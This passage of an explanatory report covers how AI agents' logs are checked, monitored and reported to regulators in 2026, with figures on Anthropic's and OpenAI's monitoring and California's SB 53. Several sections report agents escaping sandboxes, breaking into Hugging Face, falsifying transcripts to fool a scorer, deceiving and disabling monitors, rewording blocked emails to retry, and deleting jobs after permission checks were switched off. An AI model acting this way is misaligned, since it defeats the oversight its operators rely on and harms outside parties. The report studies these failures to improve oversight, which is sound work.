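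Basin and colleagues also handle entries that arrive late or out of order. One of their rules is that a customer who makes a transaction above a threshold, say $2,000, must make no other for three days. If Alice spends $2,500 at noon on Monday and $40 at noon on Wednesday, she has broken the rule, even if all of Tuesday's log is missing. If instead the log has no second transaction by noon on Thursday but is missing two hours on Tuesday, the verdict is "unknown". It becomes "comply" if sequence numbers then show that nothing happened in those two hours.

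Filling a gap never overturns a definite verdict, so a manager who gets "violate" from half a log can act on it at once. This guarantee covers only missing and late entries, so a false entry may still lead to a false verdict.

Logs can also contradict each other. The gateway may record an approval that the approver's own system lacks. A checker could mark the approval as unknown, or the company could decide in advance whether to count disputed events as having happened. For the office, it would make sense to count an email as sent if either log contains it, but to count an approval only if both do. This will cause some false alarms, but anyone faking an approval would have to falsify two records.

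Marking each event separately as unknown can throw information away. In an example from Taleb and colleagues, a program writes the message "open" both when it opens a file and when it opens a network connection. If a checker marks both events as unknown, it has to allow that neither happened, although one of them certainly did. Their monitor instead evaluates every complete log that fits the evidence and returns each possible verdict with the share of those logs that lead to it.

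These shares approximate probabilities only when the possibilities are about equally likely. Suppose two entries are missing between a draft and its sending, and each could have been an approval, a query, a retry or a block. Of the 16 combinations, 7 include an approval, so the monitor would give "comply" a share of 44%. But if only one entry in a hundred is normally an approval, the chance that the missing entries include one is about 2%.

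Someone still has to deal with what the checker can't decide. The program by Garg and colleagues can check the unresolved part of a rule again when more of the log arrives or someone merges in another department's log. They estimated that it could fully check 17 of the 84 clauses on disclosure in the American health-privacy rules, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. The remaining clauses depended more heavily on human judgement. Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues (2016), in *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs*, distinguish strong from conditional compliance. A verdict such as "compliant, provided that a manager approved draft 2 on Tuesday" is more useful to an auditor than "undecidable", because the auditor then knows whom to ask.

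### Recovering authorship from the text alone

Sometimes an investigator has no log to check. The office agent's email may have been forwarded into another company's ticketing system, where only its text remains. If several agents contributed to the email, the investigator may still want to know which one wrote the sentence about the diagnosis.

Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose a kind of watermark for this. A language model chooses each token from many candidates, and the method slightly shifts their probabilities in a pattern that depends on the agent's secret key. An auditor who holds all the keys can calculate a score x_j(a) for how well token j fits agent a's pattern. A single token reveals very little, so the auditor averages the scores over a window of w tokens starting at position t:

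`f(t, a) = (x_t(a) + x_(t+1)(a) + … + x_(t+w−1)(a)) / w`

The agent with the highest average probably wrote that stretch, and a lasting change in the scores suggests that another agent took over.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models that guessed from the text alone, without the watermark, got less than 33% right. The watermark made no significant difference to how well a small model solved arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

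A harder test was to name the agent responsible for a failure. With intact transcripts, accuracy was 33% to 54%, depending on how the researchers asked the question, and the watermark didn't improve it. After they removed the agents' names, accuracy fell to between 0% and 4.2% without the watermark and to between 21.5% and 24.5% with it. An investigator who relied on the watermark would therefore still blame the wrong agent, or none, at least three times out of four.

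The watermark has to be in place before anything goes wrong. Heavy rewriting degrades it, and the researchers did not test whether one agent could forge another's. It also can't supply facts that never appeared in the text. It might show which agent wrote about the diagnosis, but not whether anyone approved the email. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues say the method does not replace good logging, because it can't check a policy or repair an altered record.

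### What to do with an undecidable case

Some cases will remain undecidable, and the company will still have to decide whether the agent keeps working. It can treat such a case as compliant, treat it as a violation, or restrict the agent until someone fills the gap. Its choice will affect how carefully people keep records from then on.

| Default | Result for the 1,000 actions | What it rewards | Main danger |
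|---|---|---|---|
| Treat as compliant | 0.9% violations | Losing records | Nobody repairs the log |
| Treat as a violation | 10.9% violations | Complete records | False entries to fill the gaps, and alarms that staff ignore |
| Restrict until closed | 0.9% to 10.9%, still open | Quick repairs and a spare recorder | Pressure to declare the gap closed too soon |

People who haven't thought about undecidable cases usually treat them as compliant. This default rewards a company for careless record-keeping, because every violation missing from the log improves its figures. If the people training an agent score it on such figures, the agent could also learn that a missing entry is as good as a clean one. The argument for the default is fairness to individuals. An employee shouldn't lose their job over an email that looks unapproved only because a disk failure destroyed the approval entry.

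Treating every gap as a violation reverses the incentive, and is appropriate when the company could easily have kept the record. But it can work badly when gaps are common or innocent. For example, MonPoly flagged many ordinary runs when it checked logs without approval entries, and people soon stop reading such alarms. Staff also have a reason to add approval entries after the fact, which replaces an innocent gap with a false record. Anyone who wants to harm the company can also do so just by damaging its log.

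Restricting the agent is established practice in computer security. CSF Tools' *AU-5* reproduces a control from NIST, the American standards agency. Under it, an organisation defines which logging failures trigger a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced mode, unless another means of logging is available. Older wording on STIG Viewer suggests a partial shutdown where an organisation depends on the system and a complete one may be too drastic. Under a partial shutdown, the office agent could keep drafting emails while a person sends them. But CSF Tools' *03.03.04*, from a related NIST publication, also lists overwriting the oldest records and ceasing to produce new ones as possible responses. Both keep the system running with an incomplete record, so in practice they are close to the lenient default.

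A restriction gives the operator a reason to fix the recorder promptly, and it doesn't require anyone to guess what happened. However, it also lets someone stop the agent by attacking the log, and the people who need the agent back will press for an early restart, much as OpenAI resumed its evaluations in July once it had rebuilt the compromised server. Someone who doesn't depend on the agent's output should therefore decide when to lift the restriction, and they should require a successful planted test first.

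Some gaps can never be filled because no copy of the missing entries exists. In that case, it makes little sense to restrict the agent indefinitely. Once the recorder works again, the company can restore the agent's permissions, keep the cases affected by the gap on file as undecidable, and publish its violation rate as a range.

For most deployers, the sensible choice is to restrict the agent, give individual employees the benefit of the doubt, and treat the gap itself as a breach of the duty to keep records. Investigators may never find out whether an unrecorded email was approved, but it is usually easy to show that the recorder was off for three hours and that nobody responded to the alert.

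## Reading the record in time to act

A complete, tamper-evident log won't stop the office agent from leaking data if nobody reads it until a customer complains. Before a record can change what an agent does next, someone has to select it, a program or model has to read it and raise an alert, a person has to judge the alert, and someone with the power to intervene has to act on it. Each step takes time and misses some cases.

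### Reading everything or a sample

Reading every run gives the best chance of catching behaviour that happens only once. Sampling costs less, exposes less personal data, and works well for measuring common faults. If 5% of an agent's runs contain a particular fault, a random sample of 1,000 runs will usually estimate that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

Anthropic does some of each. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog rud.is, lists how much of the company's internal traffic its after-the-fact monitors read.

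| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent harnesses | Output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning that involves tools | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with a large potential effect, from common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic that involves tools | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

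The rates roughly follow the risk, which is sensible, but 0.2% is very low for catching anything brief. If the monitor picks model calls at random, a harmful action that takes one call, such as deleting a database, has a 1 in 500 chance of being read. If an attack is spread over 1,000 calls, the monitor has an 86% chance of reading at least one of them.

According to rud.is, Anthropic has caught several attacks through compromised customer accounts only by comparing many requests over time. This is one reason Anthropic wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days.

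The unread share can also be the most dangerous. One Anthropic employee, whose AI use nobody logged or monitored, gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions made the agent start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published two weeks after the risk report, says the company has extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

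A switched-off monitor reports no problems, so it looks the same as a working monitor that has found none. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology did not run on conversations between its models and outside contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that one setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so reviewers received no flags from around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse, according to rud.is. Sending a daily test message that the filter should flag would have exposed the fault within a day.

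### Fixed rules or a model

A fixed rule, such as "alert if an email to an outside address contains an account number", runs quickly, takes little compute and gives the same result every time. Anyone can see why it raised an alert. But it catches only what its author anticipated, so an agent that wrote the account number out in words would get past it. A model can recognise the reworded version, but it takes more compute, may give different results for the same text, and can be misled by what it reads.

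Simple scans and reading by a model work well in sequence. To find incidents in which its models had broken into real systems, Anthropic first scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This left 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for Claude to read. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

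A first stage that takes little compute is suitable here because reaching the internet usually leaves a web address in the transcript. This kind of first stage would discard most cases of rudeness and deception before they reached the model, because they leave no such mark.

### How many alerts are real

Suppose that 100 of an agent's million runs are harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It will raise 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones (0.1% of 999,900), so only about 8% of its alerts will be real. In general, if b is the share of runs that are harmful, r the share of harmful runs that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags:

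`share of alerts that are real = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)`

When harm is rare, f matters much more than r. Catching all 100 harmful runs would raise the share of alerts that are real to only 9%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 15%.

If the monitor covers only 60% of runs, chosen without regard to harm, it finds 54 of the 100 harmful ones. Of the 46 it misses, 40 are runs it never read, so a better model would catch at most six more. The table compares this with two other arrangements. In one, the company reads only the riskiest fifth of runs, which in this example include 80 of the harmful ones. In the other, a second reader checks every alert and passes on 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones.

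| Arrangement | Harmful runs found | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every run | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| Read a random 60% | 54 | about 600 | 8% |
| Read the riskiest 20% | 72 | about 200 | 26% |
| Read every run, then check each alert | 81 | about 50 | 62% |

At 15 minutes per alert, a person needs about 272 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, to judge the alerts in the first row, and 33 hours to judge those in the last. The second reader misses nine real cases, but a tired person who has just dismissed 200 consecutive false alerts might easily miss more.

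Reading the riskiest fifth of the record finds more harm than reading a random 60%, and takes a third of the work. But this depends on the company correctly judging where the risk is. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents when other agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

### What three developers have published

OpenAI's figures for those coding agents are the most detailed. Shapiro's *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (2026) summarises OpenAI's account of the first five months. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking read the full record of each session, including the chain of thought, and gave it a severity level. It covered all but 0.1% of the traffic, tens of millions of runs in total. About 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests by staff, reached moderate severity and were sent to people for review. None reached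 the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming against its users.

If "tens of millions" means 20 million, one run in 20,000 produced an alert for human review. False alarms at that level must therefore be much rarer than in the example above. But OpenAI also describes getting round restrictions, deceiving the user and hiding uncertainty as common, by which it means less than 1% of traffic. Even a tenth of 1% would be 20,000 runs, which is 20 times the number of alerts. Most of the misbehaviour that the monitor recognised was therefore probably below the level that triggers human review, so the number of alerts depends heavily on where OpenAI set that level.

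The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported themselves, and others that they had not. This is encouraging, but employees tend to report what is obvious, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor catches subtler cases that employees also overlook. Even for the obvious cases, if employees had reported 30, a monitor that misses 10% of such cases would still have had about a 4% chance of catching them all. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet say with confidence how much the monitor misses. In one test, the monitor caught every attempt by an agent to sabotage OpenAI's code, but OpenAI considers that test unrealistically easy.

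Anthropic's monitors send researchers about 50 cases a week after a second stage removes false alarms, according to rud.is. OpenAI's 1,000 alerts in five months average about 46 a week. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the companies have different amounts of traffic and different definitions, or both may have set their thresholds to produce about as many cases as their reviewers can handle.

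Google DeepMind has released less. Shah and Flynn (2026) report in *Securing the future of AI agents* that a prototype has reviewed a million coding-agent tasks, and that most of the flagged events came from agents misunderstanding a request or being too eager to fulfil it, rather than from hostile intent. They measure monitoring by coverage, recall (the share of misbehaviour it catches) and time to response. These are the right measures, but the article gives no values for them.

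### Before or after an action takes effect

A monitor that reads a record afterwards doesn't slow the agent down, and its false alarms take up only the reviewer's time. Checking each action beforehand can prevent harm, but every false alarm then interrupts legitimate work. Shah and Flynn recommend delayed review for low-risk, reversible actions and blocking for high-risk ones. The office agent could then save drafts freely, but the monitor would check each email before it left the company, since nobody can recall an email once the recipient has read it.

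Delayed review may come later than it sounds. Shapiro writes that OpenAI's monitor classifies each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion. If that means the end of a whole session, an AI system could do a lot of damage during a long session before the monitor classifies it. Anthropic found that the runs in which Claude models attacked real systems each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

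Developers also have to decide what happens after a block. After those incidents, Anthropic built a classifier for its test environments that stops the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Auto mode, a feature of its Claude Code product, blocks the action but tells the agent why and lets it continue. After three refusals in a row, it asks the user. This milder response suits an agent that has made an honest mistake and can correct it. But the explanation also gives an agent that is trying to get past the check the information it needs, and the office agent managed its retry with less information.

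Anthropic tested several monitors on records of three of its incidents. The new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, while auto mode would have stopped two of the three attacks. A monitor that read the chain of thought afterwards missed the most serious attack, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Anthropic built the blocking monitors after the incidents to catch this kind of escape. Still, the missed attack shows that a monitor should check an agent's justifications against its tool results.

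### When AI agents read the transcripts

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows why people delegate reading to AI agents even though the agents make mistakes. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. If the transcripts averaged 3 million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need nearly 100 working years to read them all once. OpenAI eventually let the team process 400 million tokens a minute, which in principle was enough to run every transcript through a model in about ten minutes. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in computing credits, and says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI.

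These AI agents missed data, invented differences between transcripts and played down a deceptive attack, and the researchers took some time to notice the missing data. When METR asked another agent to review the account of the attack, the second agent suggested that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the attacker had approval from fellow attackers on the message board.

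A second reading by the same model is a weak check because it is likely to miss the same cases. If two readers each miss 10% of cases, together they miss 1% when their misses are independent, but still 10% when they miss the same cases. Using a different model may help, though models trained in similar ways may make similar mistakes.

Spot checks were difficult too. The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, often without highlighting the most important findings. Transcript excerpts were hard to understand without a lot of context. METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Giving the agents better instructions helped somewhat.

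The company can also compare the number of transcripts that go in with the number that appear in the results, which would catch missing data. Requiring an exact quotation for every finding makes inventions easy to spot, because a program can search for the quoted words. Quotations don't reveal faults the reader missed, so the company can plant transcripts with known faults and count how many the reader finds. Anthropic's large scan passed a test of this kind when it found the four known incidents again, although its designers knew what those incidents looked like.

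When harm is rare, reading a random sample of unflagged runs is a less useful way to check for what a monitor missed. In the example of a million runs, the monitor that reads everything misses ten harmful ones. A person who reads 1,000 of the unflagged runs has about a 1% chance of finding any of those ten.

Charitable readings need a different remedy. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the incident, without the preceding text. The copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than the model had been at the time. An investigator could do the same with any transcript by giving one reader only the actions and results and another the full transcript, then examining the cases where they disagree.

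Investigators also have to check which transcripts the reader received. Anthropic first relied on AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, and the search missed a set from runs with internet access. One transcript in that set contained the fourth incident, from January 2026. Staff found the set in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

### Getting from an alert to a stopped run

Human reviewers make mistakes as well. In Anthropic's training, monitors flagged faulty exercises that rewarded cheating, and a person had to decide on each flag. By spring 2026, problems were arriving faster than staff could handle them, and reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so the faulty exercises stayed in use longer. Anthropic is now tightening the grounds for dismissing a flag. When only 8% of alerts are real, a reviewer who dismisses everything is right 92% of the time, so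 accuracy is a poor way to judge reviewers. A second person should reread some of the dismissed alerts, including planted ones.

OpenAI's new rules partly remove the need for reviewers to be sure something is wrong before acting. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If those paged can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

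Putting the burden of proof on those who want to continue is the most valuable part of this. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders correctly identified what the agents were doing but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The new rule would have required a pause once they knew the alert was real, provided it counted as severe enough. On 19 July, more than five hours passed between the first alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. The new targets allow about one hour, but OpenAI's report doesn't show how often staff meet them. An hour is also too long for some agents, since the office agent could send 60 emails in that time.

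Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day because it suspected that models might have reached the internet. It identified three incidents the next day and told the affected organisations on 27 July. The decision to stop was easier than the one OpenAI's staff had faced in June, because OpenAI's disclosure two days before the review had made the danger obvious.

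OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The protocol will specify which teams take part and who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify affected parties or approve a restart. Such rules for the office agent might fit in a small table.

| Severity | Example | Who decides, and by when | If nobody decides in time |
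|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Agent reports an unfinished task as done | Team using the agent, within a week | The case goes to the agent's owner |
| Medium | Agent rewords a blocked email and tries again | The agent's owner, the same day | The agent can write drafts but not send them |
| High | Agent sends customer data without approval | Person on call, within 30 minutes | The agent stops |

"Owner" here means one named person with a named deputy, not a team. An experiment with teams of AI agents gives evidence that this matters. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Sometimes one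 agent did the work, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight others.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent's programs did. For two older models, the gap was one to five points. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix a danger to patients when they found one. Social scientists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Differences in how often agents tested the program, found dangers and fixed them statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

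Three of the usual remedies didn't reliably help: having agents review each other's work, telling every agent that it was responsible for safety, and requiring agents to report concerns to the manager. The best single measure was to appoint one agent as safety lead, to check the whole program, with the power to change any part of it. On average, this increased the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points, though results varied between models. Adding a written statement of the safety requirements raised the gain to 32 points and made it more consistent.

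AI agents aren't employees, and the study used only Claude models. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained them less well. Another model judged how the agents had behaved after being told how each run turned out, which could have biased its judgement. But Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea of diffusion of responsibility from research on human groups, and the failed remedies resemble common company policy. A rule that everyone must report concerns to a manager is much weaker than giving one person the duty to look and the power to stop the run.

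That person also needs a working way to stop the agents. OpenAI's July evaluations involved tens of thousands of agents, far too many to stop one by one, and the company is now developing tools to halt all runs of a given type at once. A company can test its own response by staging a forbidden email at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and timing how long the agent keeps running. If the alert arrives within two minutes but the person on call has to phone around for the password, a better monitor won't make the agent stop any sooner.

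## Reporting to regulators, investigators and courts

After stopping the office agent, the company may have to tell an authority what the agent did. An *incident report* is a notice to an authority or an affected party that a system caused harm, nearly caused it, or broke a limit. Regulators rely on these reports to learn about problems that nobody has complained about.

The law most likely to apply to the leaked email is the GDPR, a data-protection law rather than an AI law. It requires a company to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company must also document any breach it decides not to report, so that the authority can check that decision.

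### Who must report what, and by when

The rules for AI and automated vehicles differ widely. California's law SB 53 defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | Events covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", most of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
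| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Signatories with the most powerful models, to the European Commission's AI Office | Much the same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days from learning of the model's involvement; 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
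| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Close to California's list | 72 hours from learning of an incident, or of facts that make one a reasonable belief |
| US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles, as amended in 2025 | Named manufacturers and operators, to the road-safety regulator NHTSA | Crashes with the automation in use up to 30 seconds beforehand, for example if someone dies or the car hits a pedestrian | 5 days from notice; monthly for minor crashes of self-driving cars |

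Article 73 has little practical effect yet. The European Commission announced that it would apply from August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the rules for high-risk systems generally, including the EU's logging duty, have been postponed to December 2027 or August 2028.

The code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code mainly sets out how to do this.

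The required contents also differ. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted law, which requires a report to include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may choose to amend the report later. Under the EU code, signatories must report the chain of events, the harm, the model's role and an analysis of the cause. They must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

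Updates matter because early reports usually contain few details. If SB 53 had covered the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August, 15 days after the company linked its agents to the attack. OpenAI published its account of the missed warnings three weeks after that date, and the reporting rule would not have required it to send California the new information.

### The gap in California's law

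SB 53 defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The table compares the law's four kinds of critical safety incident with what happened in July 2026.

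| Critical safety incident | The July intrusion |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury | No reported theft of weights, and no reported injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | An unsupervised cyberattack, but no reported harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injuries |
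| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), shows that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan then listed thresholds for spending, deaths or injuries, and damage. Neither she nor Snow mentioned deception. Snow also acknowledged that the state had learned of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta from voluntary disclosures.

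KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the gap partly to OpenAI running a safety evaluation, which it describes as expressly excluded. The statute excludes evaluations only in its fourth category, and only those designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

The fourth category arguably applied, because the agents falsified tool calls and took over a server that was supposed to contain them. But METR says they altered transcripts to fool an automated scorer, and a scorer may not count as "controls or monitoring". The behaviour must also have shown a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it did. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published the details, so the state's view in August can't have taken the falsified transcripts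 into account.

The office still seems to hold this view. It told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Legislators created most of this gap late in the process. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the changes to the bill included limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* dates the condition of "death or bodily injury" to the same final amendments. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to tech industry lobbying. The harm condition keeps out trivial reports, but it also excludes reports of near misses, which arrive while there is still time to prevent harm.

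### A deadline that may never start

Companies that read their logs less often can report incidents later, or never, and still comply with a rule that gives them 15 days from discovery. Suppose that agents at three companies each cause a reportable incident on 1 March. The first company reads its logs every day, discovers the incident on 2 March and must report it by 17 March. The second reads its logs once a quarter, discovers the incident on 1 June and has until 16 June. The third never reads its logs, so it never has a deadline.

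Anthropic was for a time in the third company's position, because it searched its old test logs for such incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure.

The American crash-reporting order deals with part of this problem by defining notice broadly. A manufacturer has notice once it receives an allegation from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. This works for cars because somebody outside the company usually sees a crash. It would work less well for AI agents, whose targets may notice nothing until an outsider tells them, as happened to the US Department of Education.

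SB 53 also doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. An internal team at OpenAI saw forbidden internet access in late May. If such access had been reportable and the team's observation had counted as discovery, a report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

A rule that requires companies to report the incidents they discover must therefore also require them to look for incidents. It would also help if each report stated what share of the company's agent activity people or automated systems had read, since "no incidents" means very little from a company that reads 1% of its records.

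### OpenAI's proposal to amend the law

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI defines these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

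The word "could" improves on the current law because it would include near misses, but the rest of the definition is narrow. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki, which apparently revealed nobody's secrets. It also may not cover the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own package server, although that was the clearest warning of what followed.

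OpenAI opposed California's first AI safety bill, and did not support SB 53 until the governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warning that the extra requirements could create a "moat" around established developers. A year earlier, OpenAI had argued that large firms can absorb compliance costs that young companies often can't. Kimura also accepts that the safeguards may be necessary. Limiting the duty to developers above a certain revenue would address much of the objection, and SB 53 already applies some of its duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

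The proposal came in the last days of the legislative session. In September, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (2026), still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of the things California needed to do.

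### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports allegations that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that Bonta considers the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

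For anyone who relies on voluntary disclosure, the most important allegation is that OpenAI made public only about a third of the cases in which its agents escaped its control during tests. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the company admitted to investigators that there were more than 80 such cases, but it had told the public about only 27. Some of the difference may come from definitions, since a loss of control may not meet a company's own criteria for publication. But nobody outside OpenAI could have calculated the larger figure from the published reports. The state obtained it after opening an investigation and serving a subpoena.

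The complaint also describes behaviour that resembles the fourth category in SB 53. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI's models "attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". Bonta also cites an early October report in which OpenAI said that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The exclusion for evaluations would be hard to apply to those agents. The public can't check whether OpenAI reported them to the state, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first annual summary, with anonymised totals, is due from January 2027.

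California wants the court to order changes, restitution and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants fines of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of the roughly 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total about $265,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The court might count violations differently, but the other orders probably matter more than the fines.

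OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also reports OpenAI's argument that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab". That may be true, but it doesn't answer the allegation about undisclosed incidents.

### The European Commission's inquiries

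The European Commission began by sending OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. The requests cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

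As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales.

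The AI Act is hard to apply to the case because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers models that escape from a test at all. Citing people familiar with the matter, Stanciuc reports one argument for the Commission, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol as well as a pre-release model, and the exemption may fit the pre-release model better.

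Authorities need precise facts to apply such a distinction, and they don't always have them. In August a group of American state attorneys general demanded more transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as one that OpenAI had "released", when the company was testing it internally.

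### What Cruise left out of its reports

A report can arrive on time and still mislead its readers. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, provides the best-documented example.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and started to pull the car over. The car then dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, before it stopped again.

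The car had recorded all of this. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. At those meetings, staff played a video, planning to let it "speak for itself". Internet problems interrupted the playback in several meetings, and nobody from Cruise told the officials in words that the car had dragged the woman. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part of the video up to the first stop, but Cruise disputed this.

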